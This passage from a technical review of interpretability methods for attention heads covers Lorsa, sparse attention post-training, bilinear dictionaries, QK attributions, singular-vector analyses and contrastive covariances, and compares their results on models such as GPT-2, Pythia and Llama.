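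A Lorsa activation also splits exactly into contributions from source tokens, as in direct feature attribution. The contributions to an SAE feature may come from a dozen heads with different attention patterns, but those to a Lorsa activation all come from one pattern, so one can then ask which features in the query and the keys produced it.

### Thousands of heads, but far fewer attention patterns

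He, Wang and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads that share each set | 64 | 128 |

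The last two rows are a compromise. Ideally the queries and keys would be one-dimensional too, so that each head linked one feature at the current token to one feature at the source. But the error rose sharply when they had fewer dimensions than in the original heads (64 in Pythia-160M), probably because some operations have to match many things. An induction head, for instance, compares the current token with the token before each earlier token.

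In Pythia-160M, a full-size set of query and key weights has 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 parameters, while a Lorsa head's value and output vectors have only 1,536 together. When 64 heads share one set of query and key weights, that set adds only 1,536 parameters per head. The whole layer then has eight times as many parameters as a standard attention layer.

The 6,000 heads therefore have only 96 different attention patterns. A group of 64 heads that share a pattern is almost the same as one ordinary head whose 64 output dimensions can switch on and off separately. He, Wang and colleagues still count them as individual heads because the heads in a group often do related but distinct things, and in some groups they seem unrelated.

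One experiment tested whether Lorsa needs to learn new attention patterns. When the query and key weights started at random values, the layer left 11.3% of the output's variance unexplained. Starting from the original heads' weights left 11.2% unexplained, and keeping those weights frozen left 12.4%. Learning new patterns therefore explained only slightly more variance than reusing the original ones.

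With frozen weights, each Lorsa head has to use the attention pattern of one original head, so the result bears on attention superposition. Jermyn and colleagues put the same restriction on their transcoders and needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. In Lorsa, the restriction raised the error by only about a tenth at the same sparsity. The two results may be compatible because they measure different things, but Lorsa's makes the restriction look less harmful.

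The same group's later code documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, gives users more freedom. It suggests using several times as many sets of query and key weights as the original layer has heads, but allows fewer if memory is short. The number of sets should never fall below the original number of heads, because the error rises steeply there. The example settings for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B have 65,536 Lorsa heads and 16 sets, so 4,096 heads share each attention pattern.

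### What the heads do

Many Lorsa heads are narrow versions of known attention heads. One in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its queries respond to the current token, for example "thank", and its keys respond to an earlier "you" that followed the same token. Others perform induction for last names or after "and" and "with". He, Wang and colleagues also found successor heads, a copy suppression head, and attention sinks, which attend almost entirely to the first token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads attend from every later token in a passage back to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. These heads may keep the topic available for later predictions.

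#### How Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62="

The most detailed example is the sum "36+62=". To answer it, the model has to bring both numbers to the position of the equals sign. He, Wang and colleagues found six Lorsa heads that do this, three for each number. They plotted each head's activity over a 100 × 100 grid of possible sums to find out what it responds to.

| Number | Layer | The head responds to |
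|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | numbers from 27 to 43 |
| 36 | 16 | numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 36 | 16 | numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | numbers that end in 2 |
| 62 | 15 | numbers from 55 to 99 |
| 62 | 15 | numbers from 38 to 63 |

No single head identifies either number, but together the six heads give the later parts of the model both numbers exactly. The second and third heads for 36 have only the last digit 6 in common, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. For 62, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, and 62 is the only number in that range that ends in 2. The later parts of the model must still add the numbers, presumably in the MLPs, where other researchers had already found a similar collection of rough rules.

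The heads' strongest examples in ordinary text mostly fit these descriptions. For example, the first head attends to numbers near 30. But a head can follow different rules for different operations. The head for numbers that end in 2 responds to the second number in an addition, to the smaller number in a subtraction, and only to 2 or 12 as the second number in a multiplication. Other heads are active for multiplication and division but show no pattern for addition.

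This is a neat account of a computation that no single original head would have revealed. But it treats each head as either active or inactive, while real activations are graded and may blur at the edges of a range. A stronger test would change the activations of the three heads for 36 to those for another number, such as 47, and check whether the model gives the matching sum.

#### Induction inside a token

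The 2026 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds a new type of head, the subtoken induction head, which matches characters instead of whole tokens. In an example from an unofficial summary of the paper, the name "Marion" first appears as one token and later as two, "M" and "arion". At the "M", the head predicts "arion".

An ordinary induction head would have nothing to match here, because the token "M" has not occurred before. The subtoken head has to match "M" to the first letter of "Marion" and then predict the rest of the word. Researchers studying whole heads could easily miss this behavior, because it would show up as a few odd cases among many examples of ordinary induction.

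### Comparison with SAEs

He, Wang and colleagues compared Lorsa with SAEs of the same size on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of a head or feature from eight texts that strongly activated it. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the activations on eight more texts, half of them strong examples and half random. In a second version of the test, it explained and predicted which source tokens contributed to an activation.

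Running the two tests on 12 layers gave 24 comparisons, each with 100 heads and 100 features. In the 2025 version, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, the SAE did in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. The unofficial summary lists the same figures for the ICLR version.

About one of 24 such comparisons would be significant by chance, so some of the differences are probably real, but they go in both directions, so "comparable" is a fair description. Given Korznikov and colleagues' results with nearly random dictionaries, a Lorsa layer with random output directions would have been a useful control.

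Lorsa reconstructs attention outputs somewhat less accurately than an SAE with the same number of parameters. This is expected, because the SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct.

Lorsa's main advantage should be in tracing circuits, since it also covers the QK side. The ICLR abstract calls it superior to SAEs for this purpose. The evidence in the 2025 version consists of examples. In one, He, Wang and colleagues replaced a two-layer toy transformer's attention layers with Lorsa and its MLPs with transcoders. They could then trace the induction circuit from end to end, but found nothing more interesting in such a weak model. In their larger models, early attempts to find Lorsa heads that supply the queries or keys of later ones failed.

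### How many units belong to one original head?

Lorsa also gives an estimate of how often operations cross the boundaries between heads. He, Wang and colleagues wrote each Lorsa head's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, the results were roughly:

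| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | one half |
| 2 | one quarter |
| 3 | one eighth |
| more than 3 | one eighth |

The paper's often repeated figure, that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, fits this table only if "several" means three or more, because half of the units need at least two. The count also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as spread over two.

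Half of the units each come almost entirely from a single head, so a dictionary for that head could in principle contain the unit. A single-head dictionary would show only part of each remaining unit. But these counts don't prove superposition. The "you" head draws about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction and so may be doing the same job.

The remaining half would also be a problem for designs that assume one head per feature. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a transcoder of this kind for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It predicts the output of the whole attention block using a separate encoder for each head, so an operation that two heads share would appear as two features. The encoders also take the heads' outputs as input, after attention has taken place, so they can't explain the attention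 patterns.

### Where Lorsa falls short

The limitation that He, Wang and colleagues stress most is that heads in a group share query and key weights, so they attend to the same tokens with the same attention weights even if they are otherwise unrelated. If one head's function requires attention to commas, the other heads attend to commas too, and only their value vectors can keep the commas from affecting their output. An explanation of the attention pattern may therefore apply to another head in the group rather than the head being studied.

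Most Lorsa heads are also inactive, even after a search for better settings, so the working layer is much smaller than its nominal 6,000 or 32,000 heads. Wang and colleagues, who traced dead features to the low effective rank of attention outputs, help with this by using an initialization that gives each original head an equal share of the Lorsa heads. The value vectors start along the directions in which that head's values vary most, and its OV circuit determines the starting output directions. OpenMOSS now recommends this method. It makes training easier but starts each Lorsa head within a single original head, which could affect how many Lorsa heads end up spread over several original heads.

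Lorsa and SAEs usually have large errors on the same layers and tokens, and those errors point in related directions. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that both methods may miss very rare features, or parts of the output that are not sparse or not linear. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

Finally, each Lorsa layer imitates one attention layer, so an operation that spans two layers appears as separate pieces. A Lorsa layer may also use a different mechanism from the layer it imitates. It is trained to match that layer's output, and with eight times as many attention patterns, it may do so by attending to different tokens.

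### Changing the model instead

The alternative is to make the model itself simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training an existing model until its heads attend between very few pairs of tokens. They add a random gate $g_{ij}$, either 0 or 1, to each attention weight:

$$P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

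The gate uses the head's existing query and key, so the method adds no learned weights. A dot product of 0 opens the gate half of the time, and one of −4 opens it about 2% of the time. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, which softmax can't do because its weights are never zero.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen target. The pressure to close gates rises when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above. Draye and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 Small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

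| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Text length in training | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. On a 64-token text, the sparse GPT-2 uses fewer than ten connections per head on average, and many heads are almost entirely inactive. An ordinary head can't switch off, because its softmax weights must sum to one, and it often places them on the first token. These attention sinks almost disappear from layer 5 onward in the sparse GPT-2. OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B found hidden information as reliably as the dense one.

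The circuits became much smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original model to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it copies a string of letters, and 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The drop in connections is partly built in, since training removes connections directly. The drop in heads is more informative because the training objective has no term for the number of heads.

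Sparse attention also simplifies explanations in terms of features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" raise the score of "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the effect, all directly from "large" to the last token, compared with more than forty heads in the original model. Computing a graph of such effects took minutes in the sparse model instead of hours, because closed connections contribute nothing.

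The resulting explanation applies to a different model from the original. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks before and after training, only 40–50% were the same. For individual connections on ordinary text, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers don't regard this as a failure, since their aim is to reorganise the computation into something simpler. But we can't simply infer from the sparse version how the original GPT-2 copies a letter. The method is more useful for a developer who is willing to deploy the sparse model, though even then each remaining connection carries a 64-dimensional value vector that may mix several features.

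## Decomposing where a head attends

A dictionary for a head's output describes the information that reaches a token. It can't explain why the head attended where it did, because different reasons for attending can lead to the same output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An output dictionary could show a "Sally" feature arriving at the last token, but the same feature would arrive whether the head was matching any name, the name of an aunt, or the token that followed "Aunt" earlier.

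Jermyn and colleagues regard decomposing where a head attends as the main open problem in their work on attention. They point out that, in a multiple-choice question, all the interesting logic lies in choosing which answer to attend to. Attention output SAEs and multitoken transcoders both take that choice as given. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, but many of its heads share each pattern, so it is hard to tell which head a pattern serves.

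### A score is a sum over pairs of features

An attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the residual vector at either the current token or the source token when the other vector is held fixed. The effect of a feature at one token therefore depends on the features at the other, so an explanation has to consist of pairs of features.

Suppose an SAE for the residual stream splits the vectors at the current position $i$ and a source position $j$ into features, a constant offset $b$ and an error:

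$$x_i = \sum_m f_m d_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n g_n d_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Write $W$ for the QK circuit $W_Q^\top W_K$ divided by $\sqrt{64}$. Multiplying out the score then gives

$$x_i^\top W x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m g_n\,(d_m^\top W d_n) + \sum_m f_m\,(d_m^\top W b) + \sum_n g_n\,(b^\top W d_n) + b^\top W b + \text{error terms}$$

The error terms are the five products that contain $\varepsilon_i$ or $\varepsilon_j$. With them, the equation is exact, apart from layer normalisation.

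*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the bracket in the double sum from the feature strengths that multiply it. The bracket depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so one can calculate it for any pair of features without running the model. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 600 million such pairs for each head, but if 50 features are active at each token, only 2,500 pairs contribute to the score between two tokens.

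The table shows a made-up example. The current token is the second "Aunt", where an "Aunt" feature is active at strength 2. The source tokens are "Sally", "Tom" and "felt". A "name" feature is active at strength 1 on both names, and a "follows Aunt" feature is active at strength 1 on "Sally" only.

| Current token × source token | Sally | Tom | felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" × "follows Aunt" | 2 × 1 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
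| "Aunt" × "name" | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| offset × "name" | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| error terms | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Score | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The example leaves out the terms with the offset on the source side. They are the same for every source token, so the softmax cancels them.

The first row accounts for nearly all of the preference for "Sally" over "Tom". The next two rows raise the scores of both names equally, so they explain only why the names get more attention than "felt". A large term in a score therefore does not always explain why the head attends to one token more than another, and one has to compare the same term across source tokens to find out.

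The softmax also makes much of the variation in scores irrelevant. If the best source has a score of 0, lowering another source's score from −5 to −10 reduces its weight from 0.7% to almost zero. A dictionary that reconstructs queries and keys accurately uses some of its capacity to capture such differences.

### Learning features from the pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey dealt with this in 2024 by training dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns. Their method, bilinear sparse dictionary learning, has two stages.

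In the first, two sparse networks take the residual stream before a layer as input. One predicts the queries of all the layer's heads and the other predicts the keys. Training mainly minimizes the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the true attention pattern and the one produced by the predicted queries and keys. Smaller loss terms keep the predicted queries and keys close to the real ones. Without these terms, the networks could apply the same rotation to both and still produce the correct attention scores.

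The second stage is to find which pairs of query and key features matter for the attention pattern. Multiplying the two dictionaries gives a table with one number for each combination of query feature, key feature and head. Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask that removes as many entries from this table as possible while preserving the attention pattern.

They applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary, of which between 14 and 20 were active on a token. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model recovered almost all of the prediction quality that the model lost when they removed the original patterns. This is a fairly easy test, because removing one layer's patterns does little harm. In early, less careful trials, dictionaries trained to reconstruct queries and keys directly needed about 16,000 features to match the patterns comparably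 well.

The mask removed more than 99.9% of the table's 69 million entries and left 25,000 to 51,000. Most of the removed entries involved dead features, which made up 80% to 95% of both dictionaries, and the mask could remove those entries without any effect. At most 4% of the entries can link two live features. Among these, the mask kept at least about 1%, and possibly much more.

Each dictionary had at most about 480 live features, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a layer's queries, so none was overcomplete. Many of the features were active unusually often. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that attention may use far fewer features than the residual stream holds, but they did not use resampling or other standard methods to revive dead features.

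Some of the pairs made sense. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 attend to names in the Mary and John sentences, and the same pair of features contributed most to this in both. A second query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also directed attention to names. Head 10.0 attended to names more strongly with some of these query features than with others. Wynroe and Sharkey think this may hint at why the model has so many apparently redundant heads for names, since each could specialise in some of the contexts that call for a name. One very common query feature directed several heads to the start of the text, as in an attention sink. Many other features and pairs remained opaque.

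The method's computational requirements grow with the product of the two dictionary sizes. With 24,576 features on each side, the table for one layer of GPT-2 Small would have over 7 billion entries before masking.

### Pairing each query feature with one key feature

QK diagonalization avoids the table altogether. Jermyn and colleagues route a head's queries and keys through two separate encoders and let query feature $m$ interact only with key feature $m$:

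$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \phi_m(q_i)\,\psi_m(k_j)$$

Here $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ are the strengths of the paired features. A softmax turns the sums into an attention pattern, and training minimises the squared difference from the true pattern, plus several sparsity penalties. In the simplest version, each feature is rank-1, meaning its strength at a token is a single number. Jermyn and colleagues also trained versions for all the heads in a layer, where a feature can contribute to several heads' patterns.

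Rank-1 features did not work well. The normalised squared error was hard to reduce to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features far below the head dimension, and even that error would leave a considerable part of the pattern unexplained. The limit on active features is necessary because a score is already a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. A decomposition of a 64-dimensional head that needs 64 active features is therefore no sparser than the coordinates.

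In almost every version, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, whatever the total number of features. In the single-head experiments, the other features were mostly dead or very rarely active. In the multi-head experiments, about half of the others raised scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out. Adding features normally improves an SAE's reconstruction, but here it did not.

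The induction features were often specific. Some matched surnames, some matched syllables starting with C or K within words, and others matched words for directions.

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't model attention patterns, though they don't rule out a training problem. The dominance of induction fits the first explanation. An induction head has to recognise a match for thousands of different tokens, but a rank-1 feature can test for only one property at a time. Jermyn and colleagues have since turned to features with several dimensions, which can compare whole vectors. Their note describes early work, so the result is weak evidence against the approach as a whole.

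### Attributing scores to existing features

One can also keep the features of an ordinary residual-stream SAE and calculate the sum over pairs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the terms of this sum QK attributions and list them by size. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an SAE for every layer.

On a long prompt, there are too many heads and token pairs to inspect them all. Kamath and colleagues therefore start from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features on a prompt influence one another and the model's prediction. For each link between features in neighbouring layers, they calculate how much each head contributes, then examine the attention scores of the heads that contribute most.

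Links across several layers would be much harder to divide up. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or bypass them all, which gives 13 options per layer and 2,197 routes through three layers. Placing features at every layer avoids this problem, but links through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the current prompt.

#### How the model finds "Sally"

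In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the last token. Their attributions show two rules working together, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second rule by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, so other heads probably compensate when some stop attending to "Sally".

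When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", the attention score had at least two largely independent parts. A "Mary" feature matched a "token after Mary" feature, and an "aunt or uncle" feature matched its counterpart. The full list also contains several other kinds of feature pair.

#### Heads that check an answer

In a second, more surprising case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

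They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana", called concordance heads and discordance heads. A "yellow" feature paired with a "banana" feature raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while a "red" feature does the opposite. When the concordance heads attend, they write a feature for a plausible property, and when the discordance heads attend, they write one for a discordant statement.

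Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads was enough to move attention from the concordance to the discordance heads and reverse the model's answer to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

An output dictionary could have shown the "plausible" and "discordant" features, but not the comparison that produces them. The eigenvalues of the QK circuits, which don't depend on the SAE, also support this interpretation. They are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, as one would expect if concordance heads respond to matches and discordance heads to mismatches.

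#### What the attributions leave out

The offset can be as informative as the features. On multiple-choice questions, a "correct answer" feature at the source interacts with the offset at the current token, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. Features that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. This fits Luger and colleagues' guess that a head that picks answers has a more general role.

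It is less clear how the "correct answer" feature arises, because error terms obscure the source of much of its input. Error terms can also matter in the attention score itself, as they did when Kissane and colleagues decomposed a name mover head in GPT-2 Small this way.

The attributions also explain individual attention scores but not how those scores compete. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every source token, including negative terms, but have to look for important inhibition by hand. The attributions leave out position too, which matters for induction, where the token "Sally" first has to attend back to "Aunt". They explain this attention by a match between a first name and a title, but can't show how much of it would go to the preceding token anyway.

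A decomposition of the weights can account for position. Bushnaq and colleagues write the score as a sum of interactions between query and key subcomponents, and the strength of each interaction can depend on the distance between the tokens. One can subtract the contribution of a single query-key pair, such as the one responsible for attention to the previous token, from the scores on any prompt.

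*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also starts from SAE features but decomposes both the input and the output of individual heads, so it can connect the features that determine where a head attends with the features the head writes.

### Singular vectors of the QK circuit

None of the learned features is strictly necessary to split a score. Singular value decomposition writes the QK circuit itself as a sum of at most 64 simple parts:

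$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each part tests for one direction $u_k$ at the current token and one direction $v_k$ at the source. The $u_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_k$. The decomposition has the same form as QK diagonalization, but it needs no training and gives the exact score when all 64 parts are included. It also avoids arbitrary coordinates, because the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ doesn't depend on them.

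Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, examined how many of the 64 parts GPT-2 Small's heads use. They included the heads' bias terms by appending a constant 1 to each residual vector, and looked at cases where a head placed more than half its attention on one token. They discarded the largest set of contributions that added up to zero or less and kept the rest, which usually left 20 or fewer parts and often just two or three.

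The number of parts a head used varied with its function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one part, and head 8.6 regularly used about six. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used many, presumably because it has to compare entire token identities. The counts were also small on ordinary text.

However, small counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem, because the rule lets positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, if 64 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero have a positive total, that total is typically about 5.4 standard deviations. The three largest numbers alone add up to about 6, so the rule would keep only those three even though there is no sparse structure.

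The interventions are more convincing. Franco and Crovella traced which earlier heads wrote in the directions that a later head used in the Mary and John sentences. Removing one of these contributions nearly always made the model worse at the task, and doubling it made the model better. The edits were tiny, and the residual vectors before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. As a control, they also edited along other singular vectors of the same head. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the known circuit, and the trace included 69% of the circuit's heads.

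#### Can orthogonal directions match overlapping features?

Features in superposition aren't orthogonal to each other, so it isn't obvious that orthogonal singular vectors should match them. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when they do.

Their main theorem concerns a head that should attend only when one feature $x_1$ is present at the current token and one feature $y_1$ at the source. After ideal training, its QK circuit has a single part, with

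$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

The matrix $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all features that can occur at the current token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum for the source token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, even if they overlap, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector matches the feature exactly.

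Two-dimensional examples show where this fails. The first two follow from the theorem. The third assumes a QK circuit that adds two equally strong feature pairs whose source-side features are orthogonal.

| Features at the current token | Features the head uses | Leading singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| three, 120° apart | feature 1 | exactly feature 1 |
| two, 60° apart | feature 1 | 30° from feature 1, at right angles to feature 2 |
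| two, 120° apart | both | 30° from feature 1 and 30° from the reverse of feature 2 |

In the second case, the singular vector is the best direction for reading feature 1 without interference from feature 2, but it differs from the direction in which the model writes feature 1. In the third, the singular vector mixes the two features, because two orthogonal vectors can't match two directions 120 degrees apart. Singular vectors can therefore match a feature that overlaps with features the head ignores, but they can't match several overlapping features that the head uses.

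Franco and colleagues trained a toy model to store 100 features in 50 dimensions while a head attended to 20 particular pairs. The third case did not arise, because the 40 features in those pairs became orthogonal to the others and aligned with the singular vectors during training. In a smaller run with four pairs, the most important pair aligned first and the others followed in order of importance.

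A real model has less freedom to do this, since all its heads share one residual stream and different heads may require different sets of features to be at right angles. The toy model also gave each pair a different target score, which helps because the singular vectors of two equally strong parts can be rotated within their plane to give an equally valid decomposition. When Franco and colleagues fixed the features and distributed them as unevenly as SAE features in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity with the singular vectors was still above 0.75. That is clearly better than chance, but a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. When there were more relevant features than the head had dimensions, most singular vectors still aligned with features, but some features had to share a singular vector.

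The true features of a language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether the singular vectors match them. If they do, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In the Pythia-160M heads that handle the Mary and John sentences, the contributions became more concentrated in a few singular vectors during training. This trend disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

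The control is much stronger evidence against the objection about random numbers than the counts are. The largest contributions often came from parts with small singular values, so a few dominant parts can't explain the result either. The control shows that singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but not that each one is a feature, since some may reflect a direction that many features share.

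#### From single scores to circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use singular vectors to trace why a head attends to a token on a particular prompt. Their method, ACC++, works as follows:

1. Split the residual vector into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs and the token embedding.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's singular vectors. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small has about 7,500 at the current token.
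3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, using integrated gradients, which average the effect of small changes as the signals grow from nothing to full strength.
4. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The method then repeats these steps for the earlier heads that wrote the signals. It recalculates the softmax after each removal, so unlike QK attributions, it accounts for competition between source tokens. It uses a single run of the original model and handles rotary position embeddings, the position encoding in most current models.

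The graphs were much smaller than those from an earlier version that worked with scores. For the Mary and John task, connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. Most signals used a single singular vector.

Franco and colleagues had a language model label about 51,000 signals based on the texts where each was strongest. They counted a signal as interpretable if its label passed a second test significantly more often on strong examples than on random ones. This was true of 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models. The test is fairly lenient, since a vague label can pass.

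The circuits for GPT-2 Small fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, and name mover head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 receives quite different signals, with vaguer labels about repetition and parallel structure.

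This supports Kissane and colleagues' finding that head 8.6 can also promote the right name, which previously had only SAE evidence. The label also fits their idea that the model tracks which side of "and" a name is on. However, a language model wrote the label, and the label would also fit if the model tracked only the order of the names.

ACC++ can't trace a signal back through the MLP that wrote it. Its threshold also depends on the model and dataset, and a different threshold would change the size of the circuit.

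### Starting from a known concept

Contrastive covariances work in the opposite direction. The researcher chooses a concept first and then looks for where a head's queries and keys encode it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries together with two kinds of keys, those that match the query on the concept and those that don't. They then subtract one average from the other:

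$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

If the two sets of keys are otherwise alike, everything unrelated to the concept cancels in $\Delta C$. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the concept's directions in the queries and in the keys. The number of directions needed to account for 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta C$ is an estimate of the concept's dimension.

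Lee and colleagues checked this on toy heads that had to find an item by two properties. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property when both fit in the head. When they didn't fit, the head compressed them into overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. The method therefore has trouble when there are more features than dimensions, which is the case sparse coding is meant for.

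In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, some heads pick out the items of a given category from a list, such as all the fruits. One direction was enough to represent each of five categories. Swapping the components of two items' keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention from a fruit to, say, an animal, while the same swap in a random subspace had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so the heads also use something besides this subspace.

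The second example used sentences such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about where the jam is. A head can find the box by the jam's position in the order or by the word "jam". The position took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box, and swapping only one moved less.

Lee and colleagues also split the scores into an order part, a word part and a remainder. The split can reveal mistakes that don't show in the final attention pattern, such as a score for the wrong box that the softmax makes negligible. If the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part one removes first. Because the method works with $q$ and $k$ separately from the weights, the dimension estimates also depend on the scale of the query and key coordinates, which is partly arbitrary.

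These results suggest why rank-1 features had difficulty. A single direction can represent a category, but matching by word took about ten directions, and an unsupervised method would have to discover which case applies.

### How the methods compare

The methods differ in how faithfully they reproduce the pattern, how sparse their explanations are, and what a researcher has to supply.

| Method | Faithfulness to the pattern | Sparsity | Training or known concepts |
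|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear dictionaries | recovers almost all of the prediction quality in three layers of GPT-2 Small | 14–20 active features on each side | trains two dictionaries and a mask |
| QK diagonalization, rank-1 | struggles to reach an error of 0.25 | reasonable only at a high error | trains two encoders |
| QK attributions | exact score with error terms; competition not explained | many pairs, sorted by size | needs SAEs for the residual stream |
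| Singular vectors | exact score with all 64 parts | often 2–20 parts after filtering | neither |
| ACC++ | removing the signals lowers the actual attention weight | mostly one direction per signal | neither, apart from labelling |
| Contrastive covariances | part of the score; exchanges move much of the attention | about 1–10 dimensions per concept | needs known concepts, no training |

QK attributions and singular vectors both recover the attention score exactly, but this is not much of an achievement because they only rewrite the score as a sum. The more important test is how much of the attention pattern remains after removing every term a person couldn't read. ACC++ comes closest to running this test for individual cases of attention, but it shows that the signals are necessary to keep the weight above a threshold, not that they are sufficient to produce the pattern.

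Bilinear dictionaries have the most complete test, because their reconstructed patterns replace the originals in the running model. However, the test covers only three layers of one small model, and its weak baseline may make the result look better than it is. QK attributions have the most detailed case studies and were applied to the largest model, but they carry over the residual SAE's errors, including missed, split and absorbed features.

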